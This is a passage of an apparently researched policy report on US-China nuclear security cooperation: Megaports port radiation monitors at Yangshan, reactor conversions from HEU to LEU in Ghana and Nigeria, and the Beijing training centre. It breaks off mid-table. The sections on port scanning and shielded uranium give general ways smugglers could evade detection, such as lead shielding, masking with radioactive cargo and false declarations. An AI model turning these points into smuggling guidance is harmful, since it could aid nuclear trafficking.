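The basic instrument is the radiation portal monitor, a large fixed detector that trucks drive through when entering or leaving a port. It detects gamma rays and neutrons, the two kinds of radiation most likely to escape from a container, but it cannot identify the material emitting them. The readings go to a central alarm station, where customs officers check any alarm against the declared cargo. Many ordinary goods are slightly radioactive, including bananas, fertiliser and ceramic tiles, so a declared load of tiles may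 explain an alarm.

If the paperwork does not explain the radiation reading, the officers can send the truck for a second inspection. There they use a handheld isotope identifier or a more elaborate drive-through monitor. Both measure the energies of the gamma rays. Each isotope emits a characteristic set of energies, so the officers can distinguish the natural potassium in fertiliser from uranium-235. If they still cannot explain the reading, they open the container or call in another agency.

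Containers that move from one ship to another without passing through a gate are harder to check. David Huizenga, who ran the programme for NNSA, called them a significant challenge in testimony to a Senate subcommittee (*Statement of David Huizenga*, 2008). NNSA built mobile detectors for some ports with many such containers.

NNSA normally negotiated an agreement with each country, installed the equipment and trained the operators, then paid for about three years of maintenance before handing everything over. To help choose ports, it used a model that ranked 1,100 of them, weighting the volume of traffic that could be scanned at 75% and the threat at 25%. The model put 12 Chinese ports among the world's top 100, according to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2012).

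### Yangshan, from memorandum to handover

On 2 September 2005, the U.S. Department of Energy signed a joint statement with China's customs service and its administration for quality inspection and quarantine about combating nuclear trafficking "by terrorists and others" (U.S. Department of Energy, 2005). A memorandum on Megaports followed in November. According to Xinhua's *China, US start Megaports Initiative pilot project* (2011), technical talks on the memorandum's 11 annexes ran from February 2006 to May 2007. The two sides opened the pilot project at Yangshan, a deep-water port on islands off Shanghai, on 7 December 2011, six years after the memorandum.

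Chinese requirements added to the work, though they may not explain the whole delay. China insisted that NNSA buy Chinese detectors instead of American ones, so NNSA had to test them first, with a budget of $180,000 in 2006. China agreed to scan only exports, while most other countries in the programme also scanned imports.

Xinhua reported 18 sets of detection equipment and a control centre at the opening, while NNSA reported 17 export lanes. The extra set may have been a spare or meant for second inspections. GAO lists the Shanghai installation as scanning about 81% of "total container volume". This most likely means 81% of the exports at Yangshan, since the system checked only exports, at only one of Shanghai's port areas, and so could not have scanned 81% of all Shanghai's containers.

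Only 17.6% of the loaded containers that Yangshan exported in the first ten months of 2011 were going to the United States. The monitors therefore mostly checked cargo that the Container Security Initiative did not cover, and much of the direct benefit went to other countries.

After a three-year transition, NNSA handed the system over to China Customs, which agreed to operate and maintain it over the long term. The two sides also agreed to continue technical cooperation as China installed detectors at other sites. An NNSA statement on the handover ceremony, republished by CBRNE Central, is undated, but GAO gave December 2014 as the planned date.

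### Who paid, who ran the equipment and who saw the data

The two programmes gave the Americans very different roles in China.

| | Container Security Initiative | Megaports at Yangshan |
|---|---|---|
| American agency | CBP | NNSA |
| Containers covered | High-risk containers bound for the United States | Exports through the equipped lanes, to any country |
| Who selects containers for inspection | CBP officers, using risk scores | Chinese officers, after an alarm |
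| Who inspects them | Host customs officers | Chinese customs officers |
| Who pays | CBP for its officers, and generally the exporter for inspections | United States about $19.1 million, China $256,000 |
| What the Americans see | Cargo details from shipping lines, and what the hosts report | Reports of smuggled material, but no routine scanning data |

GAO concluded in 2012 that China was "not fully participating" in Megaports. GAO cited the single port, the exports-only rule, the Chinese equipment, the missing data and the small financial contribution. NNSA objected to all five points.

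The most important disagreement was over data. For most countries, Oak Ridge National Laboratory analysed the scanning records every month to see whether the monitors were working, how many containers they had checked and how often they raised an alarm. China withheld these records because it considered the trade information in them proprietary. NNSA said its arrangement with China provided for sharing information about any smuggled material the Chinese detected or seized. GAO answered that without the routine data, NNSA had no consistent way to know whether the Chinese were using the equipment properly, or at all.

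GAO is right on this point, because neither an idle monitor nor a working one that finds nothing would report a detection. But other countries had similar worries to China's. Huizenga had told the Senate in 2008 that some countries had laws against sharing scanning data, and that others wanted matching information about cargo leaving the United States. He explained that NNSA had avoided the problem under Megaports by receiving only data on detections and seizures, which did not arrive in real time.

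NNSA argued that a country could more easily maintain detectors made at home. GAO saw the demand for Chinese detectors as showing a lack of commitment, partly because Washington had more confidence in the performance of American-supplied equipment. Senior NNSA officials had also told GAO that American certification gave the Chinese manufacturer an advantage in the world market.

China's $256,000 was just over 1% of the combined cost, but only eight countries had formally shared costs, and by GAO's figures Panama and Singapore had paid less than China. NNSA pointed out that China had also put $20 million into a training centre for customs officers. GAO refused to count this because the centre was not part of Megaports, and NNSA's own officials had little confidence in the figure. Excluding the centre makes sense in an audit of one programme, but it understates what China spent on the wider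 effort against nuclear smuggling.

GAO's auditors visited eight ports in five countries, but none in China. Their findings on Yangshan, where the system was less than a year old, came from NNSA's documents and officials.

### The training centre at Qinhuangdao

The training centre in that dispute is in Qinhuangdao, a port city about 300 km east of Beijing. Physics Today reported that the two governments signed the agreement for it, and another for a separate nuclear security centre in Beijing, during President Hu Jintao's visit to Washington in January 2011. In its report for the 2012 nuclear security summit in Seoul, published by Beijing Review as *National Progress Report on Nuclear Security of the People's Republic of China* (2012), China promised that the centre would train officers from neighbouring countries as well as Chinese ones.

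The training centre opened in 2012. In January 2014 it held a five-day workshop for 27 participants from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macao, Malaysia, Russia and Singapore, with instructors from the US Department of Energy and several Chinese agencies, according to WCO Asia Pacific, a regional body of the World Customs Organization. The participants compared methods of detecting radiation and practised interpreting scans. By the time of the Yangshan handover, the centre had trained hundreds of Chinese customs officers.

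China Customs had been slow to take up this work. Three of its trainers, Zhao, Zhan and Liu, wrote in *The practice and exploration of nuclear security education and capacity building* (2020) that China Customs had less experience than its American and Russian counterparts and relatively backward equipment. They described courses built around tabletop exercises and practical drills, and said the centre had also helped the IAEA train front-line officers.

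*The practice and exploration of radiation detection equipment performance testing work* (2020), by the same three trainers, dates China Customs' own radiation checks to 2008, when the Beijing Olympics required tighter security. Some of its first detectors were bought and others were donated. In 2016 it invited a US national laboratory to take part in its first systematic tests of such equipment. The Americans had tested Chinese detectors ten years earlier because China insisted on using them at Yangshan, but this time China organised the tests and set its own requirements.

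### How many innocent alarms for one real source

The people who clear the alarms matter as much as the detectors, because almost every alarm has an innocent cause. A rough calculation for a port like Yangshan shows the scale.

Yangshan exported almost 3.9 million loaded containers in the first ten months of 2011, or about 4.7 million a year. If the monitors scanned 81% of these, they checked about 3.8 million. China does not share its alarm rates, so the other numbers are assumptions. Suppose that harmless cargo sets off an alarm for one container in 100, that smugglers send one real source through the scanned lanes each year, and that the monitors have an 80% chance of detecting it. Then:

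innocent alarms per real source found = containers scanned per real source × innocent alarm rate ÷ chance of detection

= 3,800,000 × 0.01 ÷ 0.8 = 47,500

Changing the assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

| Illustrative case | Innocent alarm rate | Real sources shipped | Chance of detection | Innocent alarms per real source found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | One a year | 80% | 47,500 |
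| Fewer innocent alarms | 0.5% | One a year | 80% | 23,750 |
| Rarer smuggling | 1% | One in ten years | 80% | 475,000 |
| Well-shielded source | 1% | One a year | 10% | 380,000 |

The starting case implies about 100 innocent alarms a day, which is realistic, since one port that GAO visited had about 200. If every alarm led to a 15-minute second inspection, officers would spend about 26 working hours a day on these inspections. They could make the monitors less sensitive, but then they would also miss weaker sources.

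Most ports in GAO's sample gave a second inspection to few of the containers that set off alarms. The port with 200 alarms a day inspected two or three of those containers, and officers in another country had inspected one out of 17 the day before the auditors came. They released the rest when the alarm seemed consistent with the declared cargo. NNSA encouraged more inspections but accepted that ports could not inspect every container, and it trained officers to choose based on the goods, the shipper and the route. At American ports, every alarm requires a second inspection.

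Choosing containers by their paperwork means relying on exporters' declarations, a weakness that Megaports was meant to remove. A senior official at a global port operator told GAO that it was "very easy" for exporters to lie about what a container held. A smuggler could declare ceramic tiles, which are naturally radioactive, to explain a radiation alarm.

### Shielded uranium

HEU is especially hard to detect at a port because it is only weakly radioactive. HEU emits few neutrons, and the main gamma rays from uranium-235 have so little energy that a thin layer of lead stops most of them. A smuggler can also mask the uranium by packing it with naturally radioactive goods, so that the alarm appears to have an innocent cause. GAO notes that as little as 25 kg of HEU could be enough for a bomb.

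X-ray imaging helps detect shielding because dense metal shows up as a dark block. Huizenga told the Senate that combining images with radiation scans improved the chance of finding shielded HEU, and NNSA and CBP had shown that they could do both for all US-bound containers at a few fairly small ports. But he opposed extending this to every port because of the cost and practical difficulty. At Shanghai, the Container Security Initiative called for images only of high-risk containers bound for the United States. Most exports from Yangshan therefore got at most a radiation check under the two programmes.

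Huizenga also gave examples of success. In 2003 Georgian border guards with American-supplied monitors caught a man carrying about 173 grams of HEU at a crossing on the border with Armenia. Megaports equipment in Sri Lanka detected a very small neutron source in scrap metal in 2005, and several caesium-137 sources turned up in a scrap container leaving Honduras in 2007. By 2012, 13 countries had reported about 155 finds of radioactive material under Megaports. The Georgian case shows that portal monitors can catch a small amount of HEU at a land border, but not that they can find it in a steel container among thousands of others. The seaport cases that NNSA and GAO describe involved lost industrial sources, medical isotopes and contaminated scrap. Finding these protects public health, but it is little evidence of how the monitors would perform against a careful smuggler with bomb material.

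### The 2012 audit and the agencies' replies

By August 2012 NNSA had finished 42 of 100 planned Megaports, in 31 countries. It had spent about $850 million by the end of 2011. The White House then proposed cutting the annual budget by 85%, from $132.7 million to $19.6 million, and NNSA suspended negotiations in 17 countries and cancelled planned installations in five others. NNSA had been discussing more ports with China, but the cuts made those plans uncertain.

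GAO found that NNSA could not show what the money had achieved. NNSA measured performance by the number of ports equipped and the number where the host country shared the cost. The 42 ports it counted as equipped included Southampton in England, where scanning had stopped in 2010, and four in Panama where customs officials said they scanned less than 1% of the traffic. NNSA officials agreed that they needed better measures. They considered deterring smugglers one of the main benefits but found it hard to measure.

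Coordination with the Container Security Initiative was also poor, at least at two Caribbean ports. When their proper equipment broke down, CBP officers there checked containers with personal radiation detectors, which are meant for the wearer's safety, even though the same port had suitable Megaports detectors. At one of the two ports, officers in a room next to the Megaports control room heard alarms go unanswered for several hours to a week. GAO did not know how common such problems were at the 29 ports that had both programmes.

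NNSA and the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, accepted all the recommendations, which included better performance measures, a long-term maintenance plan and regular joint reviews. But NNSA disputed some findings. For example, it said a small percentage was to be expected in Panama because it had deliberately started with the containers that CBP had already picked out.

White House budget office staff had doubts about the Megaports programme. They argued that NNSA had already equipped many of the most important ports, that smugglers could shield material or use other routes, and that money was better spent on programmes that "directly secure or remove material". They still credited Megaports with deterring terrorists and building relations with other countries. Their priorities were reasonable given how easily HEU escapes detection, but they offered no more proof than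 NNSA had that the programme deterred terrorists.

### What still operates

The Container Security Initiative is still running. It had 61 ports in September 2024, the same number as in 2022, when those ports handled 72% of container cargo bound for the United States. Shanghai and Shenzhen were in the programme in 2022, and the unchanged total suggests they have stayed.

The way CBP works there has changed, however. GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2022) shows that between about March 2020 and June 2022, staff in the United States selected the high-risk containers for both mainland ports. Hong Kong was not among the 11 ports covered remotely, and no Asian port handled targeting for its neighbours, so CBP probably still had officers in Hong Kong. The pandemic may have been the reason for remote work in China, or CBP may simply have found it practical, since it also covered ports in Canada,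 Australia and New Zealand this way. It is unclear whether American officers have returned to Shanghai and Shenzhen. Either way, CBP needs Chinese customs to inspect the containers, since staff in Virginia can only select them.

Yangshan is harder to assess. China Customs has owned and run the monitors for more than a decade and promised to maintain them, but outsiders have no scanning data to confirm that it maintains them. NNSA's role there ended with the handover, as planned, well before official nuclear contacts lapsed.

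The Qinhuangdao centre was running courses in 2020. An online database lists the agreement behind it, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the Department of Energy of the United States* and China Customs, as "active". The label is weak evidence that the two sides still work together, because the database also applies it to the 2005 *Joint Statement of Intent by the Department of Energy*, whose main purpose the Yangshan project had fulfilled by 2011.

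American policy towards Chinese scanning equipment has meanwhile hardened. In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put Nuctech, a large Chinese manufacturer of cargo scanners, on its Entity List, so anyone exporting American goods or technology to the company needs a licence, which the department usually refuses. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), Nuctech's "lower performing equipment" led to less stringent cargo screening and hampered American efforts against nuclear smuggling. The notice gave no test results to support this.

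The listing would make another project like Yangshan harder. NNSA tested Chinese detectors in 2006, bought them and later defended the choice to GAO. If China now wanted Nuctech equipment for a new joint project, the Americans would need a licence even to supply the company with controlled parts or technical data. The listing does not stop Chinese or other ports from using Nuctech scanners, and it does not directly affect the Container Security Initiative, in which host countries inspect containers with whatever equipment they have. It also does not show that anything is wrong at Yangshan, since neither GAO nor Xinhua names the company that made the monitors there.

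## Converting Chinese-built research reactors from highly enriched uranium

Port detectors can easily miss shielded highly enriched uranium (HEU), so it is safer to remove the uranium from weakly guarded buildings before anyone steals it. The United States and China did this together for the Miniature Neutron Source Reactor (MNSR), a small research reactor that China built at home and supplied to five other countries. They replaced the HEU with low-enriched uranium (LEU) in a prototype in Beijing in 2016, a reactor in Ghana in 2017 and one in Nigeria in 2018. Four other MNSRs, in China, Iran, Pakistan and Syria, still had their HEU in June 2020, and there is no public record of a conversion since.

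### What the reactors are for

The China Institute of Atomic Energy (CIAE) started up the first MNSR in Beijing in 1984. Its design resembles that of SLOWPOKE, a small Canadian reactor. The core is about the size of a large coffee can and sits at the bottom of a tall column of water, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne, NNSA collaborate with China to convert micro-reactor*. The reactor produces 30 kilowatts of heat, roughly as much as a large household boiler. The water carries the heat away without pumps.

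Scientists use MNSRs mainly for neutron activation analysis. They place a sample beside the core, where neutrons make some of the sample's atoms radioactive, and identify its elements from the radiation those atoms emit. The method can help value a mineral deposit or trace pollution. Universities also use MNSRs to train nuclear engineers.

Such a small core loses many neutrons through its surface. The designers surrounded it with beryllium, which reflects neutrons back, and used uranium enriched to about 90%, so that roughly a kilogram could sustain a chain reaction.

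The IAEA's *Supporting Nuclear Non-Proliferation* lists nine MNSRs: four in China and one each in Ghana, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan and Syria. Two of the Chinese reactors had already closed, leaving the Beijing prototype and one at Shenzhen University. Nigeria's reactor is at Ahmadu Bello University in Zaria, in the country's troubled north.

The uranium in these reactors stays weapons-grade for decades because they use so little of it. Ghana's operators assumed in their safety calculations that their reactor ran at 15 kilowatts for six hours a day, five days a week and 48 weeks a year (Odoi, Abrefah and colleagues, 2015, *Implementation of Reactor Core Conversion Program of GHARR-1*). That comes to 21,600 kilowatt-hours a year, or 0.9 megawatt-days. Fissioning one gram of uranium-235 releases about one megawatt-day of heat, so the reactor used up about a gram a year. After 22 years the core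 would still have had about 98% of its original uranium-235.

### The bargain of 2009 and 2010

American conversion programmes had concentrated on reactors supplied by the United States and the Soviet Union, which held more HEU than the MNSRs. At an industry meeting in Beijing in 2009, the United States and China agreed to convert the MNSRs as well. Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress report that the two countries settled the terms over the following year. The United States would pay $1.7 million and build a test facility in China for new LEU cores, and China would pay to convert the reactors it had supplied.

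Argonne, the American civilian laboratory that led the technical work, signed an agreement with CIAE in Beijing on 17 September 2010 covering the construction and operation of the test facility and the manufacture of the first LEU core. The laboratory's announcement, *Argonne, China sign agreement to develop Zero Power Test Facility* (2010), confirms this part of the bargain but gives no price. Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress take the division of costs from a 2013 book edited by Alan Kuperman, a specialist on phasing out HEU.

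Neither country could easily have done the work alone. CIAE had designed the reactors and could make the fuel, and China's supply agreements provided for the old fuel to be returned to China. Argonne had decades of experience redesigning reactors for LEU. The project also avoided the dispute over the weapons laboratories, because CIAE was civilian and the reactors had no military role.

Ghanaian accounts contradict the claim that China paid to convert the reactors it exported. Kwame Aboh, who managed the project in Ghana, said the US government had paid for all of it, according to the Ghanaian news site Peace FM Online. *Completion of Ghana's MNSR Conversion from HEU to LEU* (Odoi, Aboh and colleagues, 2017), a joint Ghanaian and American paper, lists "financial support" among the contributions of the United States and the IAEA, but not among China's.

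The new core for Ghana cost $1.5 million, Richard Stone reported in the Pulitzer Center's *U.S.-China Mission Rushes Bomb-Grade Nuclear Fuel Out of Africa* (2017). The whole conversion cost more than $20 million, according to a Xinhua report cited by the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The rest presumably paid for shipping containers, building work, training and transport.

Aboh's statement is probably too sweeping, since the IAEA also contributed money. China may have paid for converting its own prototype and for some of its staff's work abroad. But the United States clearly spent more than the $1.7 million, and the original bargain is a poor guide to who eventually paid.

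### The fuel calculation

Converting an MNSR meant fitting about ten times as much uranium into a core of almost the same size. The main figures come from a design study for Ghana's reactor by Ghanaian and Argonne scientists, Odoi, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Conversion of International MNSR*. To find the total mass of uranium, divide the mass of uranium-235 by the enrichment:

old core: 998.12 g ÷ 0.902 = 1,107 g, or about 1.1 kg

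new core: 1,357.86 g ÷ 0.125 = 10,863 g, or about 10.9 kg

| | Old HEU core | LEU core in the 2012 design |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 90.2% | 12.5% |
| Uranium-235 | 998 g | 1,358 g |
| Uranium-238 | about 0.1 kg | about 9.5 kg |
| Total uranium | about 1.1 kg | about 10.9 kg |
| Fuel pins | 344 | 348 |
| Power | 30 kW | 34 kW |

Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress give two figures for the uranium-235 in the old core, 990.12 g in one footnote and 998.12 g in the next. The higher figure is correct. It appears in the design study and matches 344 pins with 2.9 g each. It also fits their calculation that the new core has 36% more uranium-235, since 990.12 g would give 37%.

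The new core needs more uranium-235 to compensate for having much more uranium-238, the common isotope. Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and rarely splits in a reactor of this kind, which leaves fewer neutrons to continue the chain reaction.

The designers found room for the extra uranium by changing the fuel. The old pins contained an alloy of uranium and aluminium that was 27.5% uranium by weight. The new ones contain uranium dioxide, a much denser ceramic that is 88% uranium, so a pin of the same width can hold almost ten times as much uranium. The designers also replaced the aluminium cladding around the fuel with a zirconium alloy, which absorbs fewer neutrons.

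A working core also needs excess reactivity, a small margin beyond what sustains the chain reaction. Operators hold this margin back with the control rod and draw on it as the reactor warms up and the fuel ages. An MNSR needs a margin of between 3.5 and 4 parts per thousand. With 344 LEU pins the calculated margin was only 2.88, so the designers added four pins, which raised it to 3.87.

Even then, the neutron flux, the stream of neutrons that experimenters use, was too weak at 30 kilowatts. A reactor's power depends on how many atoms split each second, which rises with both the flux and the amount of uranium-235. A core with more uranium-235 therefore produces the same power with a weaker flux. The designers raised the power by 13%, to 34 kilowatts, to restore the flux where scientists place their samples.

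The higher power and the new fuel raised the calculated peak fuel temperature from 104 to 142°C, still far below the melting point of about 2,800°C. The uranium-238 produces some plutonium as it absorbs neutrons, but probably less than a gram a year at Ghana's assumed rate of use.

### Why the core needed a test at zero power

The final fuel was 13% enriched. The core has room for at most 350 pins, and the 12.5% design needed 348, leaving only two spare places in case the manufactured fuel turned out slightly weaker than planned. Raising the enrichment to 13% reduced the calculated number of pins to 339.

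Technicians then assembled each new core in the zero-power facility at CIAE and ran it with only enough fission to measure how many pins of the actual fuel it needed. John Stevens, a nuclear engineer at Argonne, told Stone that this allowed them to "figure out how to build the exact core for each reactor". *Conversion of the Ghana's Miniature Neutron Source Reactor from HEU to LEU* (Odoi, Gbadago and colleagues, 2017) reports that testing showed Ghana's core needed 334 pins for the right margin, five fewer than calculated.

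Ghana's reactor went back into service with 335 pins. If the pins were the same size and density as in the earlier design, the core held about 1.36 kg of uranium-235 in 10.5 kg of uranium. That is slightly less uranium than in the 12.5% design, but almost the same amount of uranium-235.

### The prototype in Beijing

CIAE converted its own reactor first. It unloaded the HEU in September 2015, began loading fuel enriched to 12.5% on 3 March 2016, and finished loading and reached full power on 26 March, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *One of China's MNSR reactors converted to LEU* (2016). The Chinese team shipped the old core to another site in China in a container designed by Argonne.

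Xu Dazhe, the head of the China Atomic Energy Authority (CAEA), said the conversion was the first time China had replaced an HEU core with an LEU one. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Xu credited the result to nuclear security cooperation with the United States. Chinese officials announced the conversion at that spring's Nuclear Security Summit. It showed that the new fuel worked, but the old fuel did not have to leave the country. In Ghana, the teams also had to move weapons-grade uranium out of a foreign capital and across two continents.

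### The part played by the IAEA

To prepare for conversions abroad, the IAEA set up a research project in 2006, three years before the American and Chinese bargain, to find out whether the reactors could run on LEU. Every country with an MNSR took part, along with American government and laboratory experts. The project gave American specialists a technical forum with the operators in Iran and Syria, whose governments had hostile relations with Washington. A working group of operators, designers and other parties followed in 2011. The IAEA published the calculations in *Analyses Supporting Conversion of Research Reactors from High Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2018) so that other operators can use them.

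The IAEA also reviewed the safety of Ghana's conversion plans. Its 2013 review team included outside experts from France, South Africa and Syria (Odoi, Gbadago and colleagues, 2014, *Efforts Made for the Conversion of Ghana's MNSR to LEU*). An agreement between the IAEA and the governments of Ghana and China provided the legal basis for supplying the new fuel (*Agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2014). The United States was not a party, although its government paid for much of the project and its laboratories ran part of it.

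Jaci Dickerson, an NNSA official, writes in *Conversion of Miniature Neutron Source Reactors from High Enriched Uranium* (2020) that earlier American conversion projects were largely bilateral, while the MNSR work relied on many countries. Dickerson credits the results to joint feasibility studies, early agreement on regulatory procedures and frequent communication.

### Ghana, 2016–2017

Ghana had its own reason to take part, because its reactor needed a new core anyway. Aboh told Peace FM Online that the fuel was past its intended life of 10 to 15 years. An MNSR has so little excess reactivity that operators add beryllium above the core to compensate for even small losses of uranium-235. The conversion gave Ghana fresh fuel without reducing what the reactor could do.

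Four other countries and the IAEA divided most of the work with Ghana's own atomic energy commission and regulator:

| Participant | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| China | Made, tested and loaded the new core; took back the old one |
| United States | Computer codes, training, containers for the new fuel, money |
| Russia | Equipment for lifting out the old core; the outer container and aircraft for its flight |
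| Czech Republic | The inner shipping cask, with a basket made for the MNSR core |
| IAEA | Feasibility project, consultants, meetings, money |
| Ghana | Site, licences, customs clearance, guards |

The Ghanaians shut the reactor down on 1 July 2016. To prepare the site for heavy loads, they replaced the crane in the reactor hall, built a concrete platform and resurfaced the access roads. Because of the country's power shortage, they planned to run the whole operation on a generator.

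Removing the core took ten days in August. Specialists from the Russian company Sosny trained the Ghanaian team on a mock-up, then certified them to use the transfer cask, a shielded container for lifting the core. IAEA inspectors broke their seal on the reactor. The Chinese team inserted detectors and pieces of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to prevent a chain reaction during the work. On the ninth day the team took out the control rod, and on the tenth they lifted the core into the cask, let it drain for an hour and closed the cask.

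The core then spent about seven weeks in a radioactive waste store, where police and soldiers guarded it around the clock. In October the team moved it to the Czech cask, dried it for about 20 hours and tested for leaks. They put that cask inside the Russian container, and the IAEA sealed it.

A Chinese team arrived on 3 July 2017, loaded the new core on 12 July and started the chain reaction the next day. The old core was flown back to China at the end of August. It had been in Ghana outside the reactor for a year, so the project itself created a temporary security problem. The reactor was also out of service for more than a year, which delayed several students' dissertations.

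The team also trained people for later conversions. Nigerian specialists watched the removal in 2016, and Pakistani researchers watched the work the following year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Research reactor in Ghana converted to LEU* (2017). The mock-up became a permanent training centre. *International MNSR Training Center in Ghana Provides HEU Removal Expertise*, by Idaho National Laboratory and Savannah River National Laboratory, describes it as a place to prepare staff from the remaining MNSR countries.

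### Nigeria, 2018

The Nigerian operators signed a contract with Argonne in November 2015 for the conversion and another with Idaho National Laboratory in May 2016 for removing the old fuel. Between the two contracts, Nigeria formally asked the IAEA for help, and the agency agreed within two months (Ahmed and Jonah, 2018, *Conversion of Nigeria's MNSR And Lessons Learned From Operator Perspective*).

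China made and tested the 13% fuel and delivered it at the end of October 2018. The IAEA's *Nigeria Converts its Research Reactor from HEU to LEU Fuel* (2018) lists China, Norway, the United Kingdom, the United States and the IAEA as the project's supporters, so more parties probably shared the costs than in Ghana. The new core started its chain reaction on 2 November and reached full power about a month later. The old fuel was back in China by early December, less than three years after Nigeria's request.

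With Nigeria, 33 countries and Taiwan had given up all their highly enriched uranium, according to NNSA (2018). By then, all 11 working research reactors in Africa ran on low-enriched uranium. Yusuf Aminu Ahmed, director of the Nigerian reactor centre, said the country did not want "any material that is attractive to terrorists".

Both governments presented the result as their own success. NNSA counted it toward the more than 6,725 kg of HEU and plutonium it had removed or accounted for worldwide. China Daily's *CNNC completes Nigerian MNSR conversion program* (2018) called it another example of the state company China National Nuclear Corporation fulfilling a pledge by President Xi Jinping. Each government could take credit at home without denying the other's part. The conversion also went ahead during a year of trade disputes between them, so until then technical cooperation had continued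 despite a sharp decline in relations.

### How much one kilogram matters

An MNSR core holds too little uranium for a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Nigeria Ships HEU to China* says one kilogram is far less than a warhead needs, although the fuel was weapons-grade. Thieves would need about 23 cores of 1.1 kg each to reach GAO's figure of 25 kg for a bomb, but all nine MNSRs together held only about 10 kg. Thieves would also have to separate the uranium from the aluminium in the fuel.

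Supporters of conversion reply that a group could combine HEU from several places. This argument is weaker for MNSRs than for larger reactors, because an extra kilogram matters most to a group that already has nearly enough for a bomb. But smugglers do deal in small quantities. The man caught at the Georgian border in 2003 had about 173 grams, less than a sixth of the uranium in one of these cores.

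The argument from precedent is stronger. If governments exempted every reactor with only a kilogram of HEU, the material would remain at many sites, each needing guards, material accounting and inspections until the fuel was removed. China would also find it harder to urge other suppliers to give up HEU if it left its own exports unconverted. Because all the exported MNSRs share nearly the same design, other conversions could use the same type of fuel and procedures as Ghana's.

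These benefits were expensive. If Ghana's conversion cost $20 million, removing the HEU cost about $18 million per kilogram. Some of that money paid for designs, equipment and training that Nigeria could also use, so each further conversion should cost less. The programme is therefore easier to justify as a way to remove HEU from a whole class of reactors than by the roughly three kilograms it has replaced, but that justification weakens the longer the remaining reactors go unconverted.

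### The four unconverted reactors

After the conversion of Nigeria's reactor, CAEA's secretary general, Liu Yongde, said China was ready to convert MNSRs in other countries, and NNSA promised to continue the work through the IAEA. In June 2020 Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress wrote that discussions were under way about which of the four remaining reactors to convert next.

**Iran.** In August 2017 Stone listed Iran among the countries that would follow Nigeria. At the time, American and Chinese scientists were also helping to redesign an Iranian heavy water reactor under the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States left in 2018. Iran's MNSR is at the Isfahan nuclear complex, which Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. An American-supported conversion there is very unlikely in the near future.

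Pakistan's reactor is at a government research institute in Nilore, near Islamabad. Pakistan makes HEU for its own nuclear weapons, so converting the reactor would do little to limit the country's supply, but it would remove one civilian target for thieves. The Pakistani visit to Ghana in 2017 showed interest but did not commit the government to anything.

**Syria.** By 2017 the Syrian government had asked the IAEA to help convert its reactor and remove the HEU, but Stone reported that this would have to wait until "conditions permit". Sources disagree about whether the reactor still runs, but its fuel would be worth stealing even if the reactor had shut down. NTI's *Der Al-Hadjar Nuclear Research Center*, which NTI stopped updating in April 2026, lists the reactor as operational. The Algemeiner's 2026 commentary *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past* describes the HEU fuel as a continuing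 proliferation concern.

Nuclear Engineering International reports that the reactor has remained under IAEA safeguards, but those inspections do not protect the fuel from theft. The nuclear material that Syria declared to the IAEA in 2026 is separate from this fuel. US officials identified the declared material as yellowcake, a refined uranium ore, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*.

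War and sanctions help explain the delays in Syria and Iran, but not the one at Shenzhen University. China owns that reactor, makes the replacement fuel and has already converted the prototype, and the old core would not have to cross a border. In 2016 Argonne mentioned talks about converting another Chinese MNSR, but in 2020 the Shenzhen reactor was still only "slated for conversion".

The lack of progress is specific to the MNSRs. NNSA is still converting reactors with other partners, and in December 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy announced that it had completed a conversion with Kyoto University. China could probably convert the Shenzhen reactor without further American help, so the decline in relations with Washington explains at most part of the delay.

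## The Beijing Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security

The Center of Excellence in Beijing trains the people who guard, measure and account for China's nuclear material. Converting a reactor removes weapons-usable fuel from one site, but China has far more nuclear material that it intends to keep and must protect. The United States and China planned the center together from 2010 and opened it on 18 March 2016. China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center (SNSTC), which belongs to CAEA, runs it and has kept it open since official American involvement ended.

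### From pledge to opening

President Hu Jintao promised the centre in April 2010 at the first Nuclear Security Summit, a meeting of world leaders that President Barack Obama held in Washington. Several other countries made similar pledges. In January 2011 Energy Secretary Steven Chu and CAEA's chairman, Chen Qiufa, signed a memorandum on building it, which the two governments announced during Hu's state visit, according to the White House fact sheet *U.S., China Sign Agreement to Establish Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security*. In later accounts, Sandia dates the memorandum to 2010, and Simon Thorpe, who writes for NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says that Obama and Hu signed it themselves. The fact sheet is better evidence on both points because it was written at the time.

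Design work began almost at once. A US government catalogue lists a February 2011 paper on storage bunkers for the centre, along with a later Los Alamos talk, *The China Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security* (2016). In 2011, Pregenzer described extensive cooperation between American and Chinese experts and expected construction to start in 2012. China set up SNSTC in November 2011 to build and run the centre, but the ground-breaking did not take place until 29 October 2013 (Zhang, *China's Nuclear Security*, 2016).

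Ernest Moniz, who had succeeded Chu as energy secretary, travelled to Beijing for the ceremony. The Washington Times (2013) reported that a day later the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, published maps and descriptions of Chinese nuclear missile strikes on American cities. Construction of the center still began that December, according to China-US Focus' *China-U.S. Nuclear Security Center Starts Operation* (2016).

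China said in its *National Progress Report* to the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit that it had completed the centre in December 2015, a year ahead of schedule. But the Chinese announcement at the 2013 ground-breaking had already given 2015 as the completion date, so the builders probably finished on time, not early. Moniz and Vice-Premier Ma Kai attended the opening in March 2016, two weeks before the last of the four summits, so both governments had a finished project to present there.

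### Who paid and who supplied the equipment

China was responsible for building the centre and for most of the fitting-out, and it pays the running costs. The United States mainly supplied specialised equipment and advice. *An Overview of the Collaboration between the China Atomic Energy Authority, and NNSA* (Yaegle, Marlow and colleagues, 2016) describes the measuring instruments that NNSA gave, and Zhang lists what the Pentagon provided. Sandia National Laboratories' *Chinese nuclear security center opens with help from Sandia Labs* names the Pentagon body as the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction.

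| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
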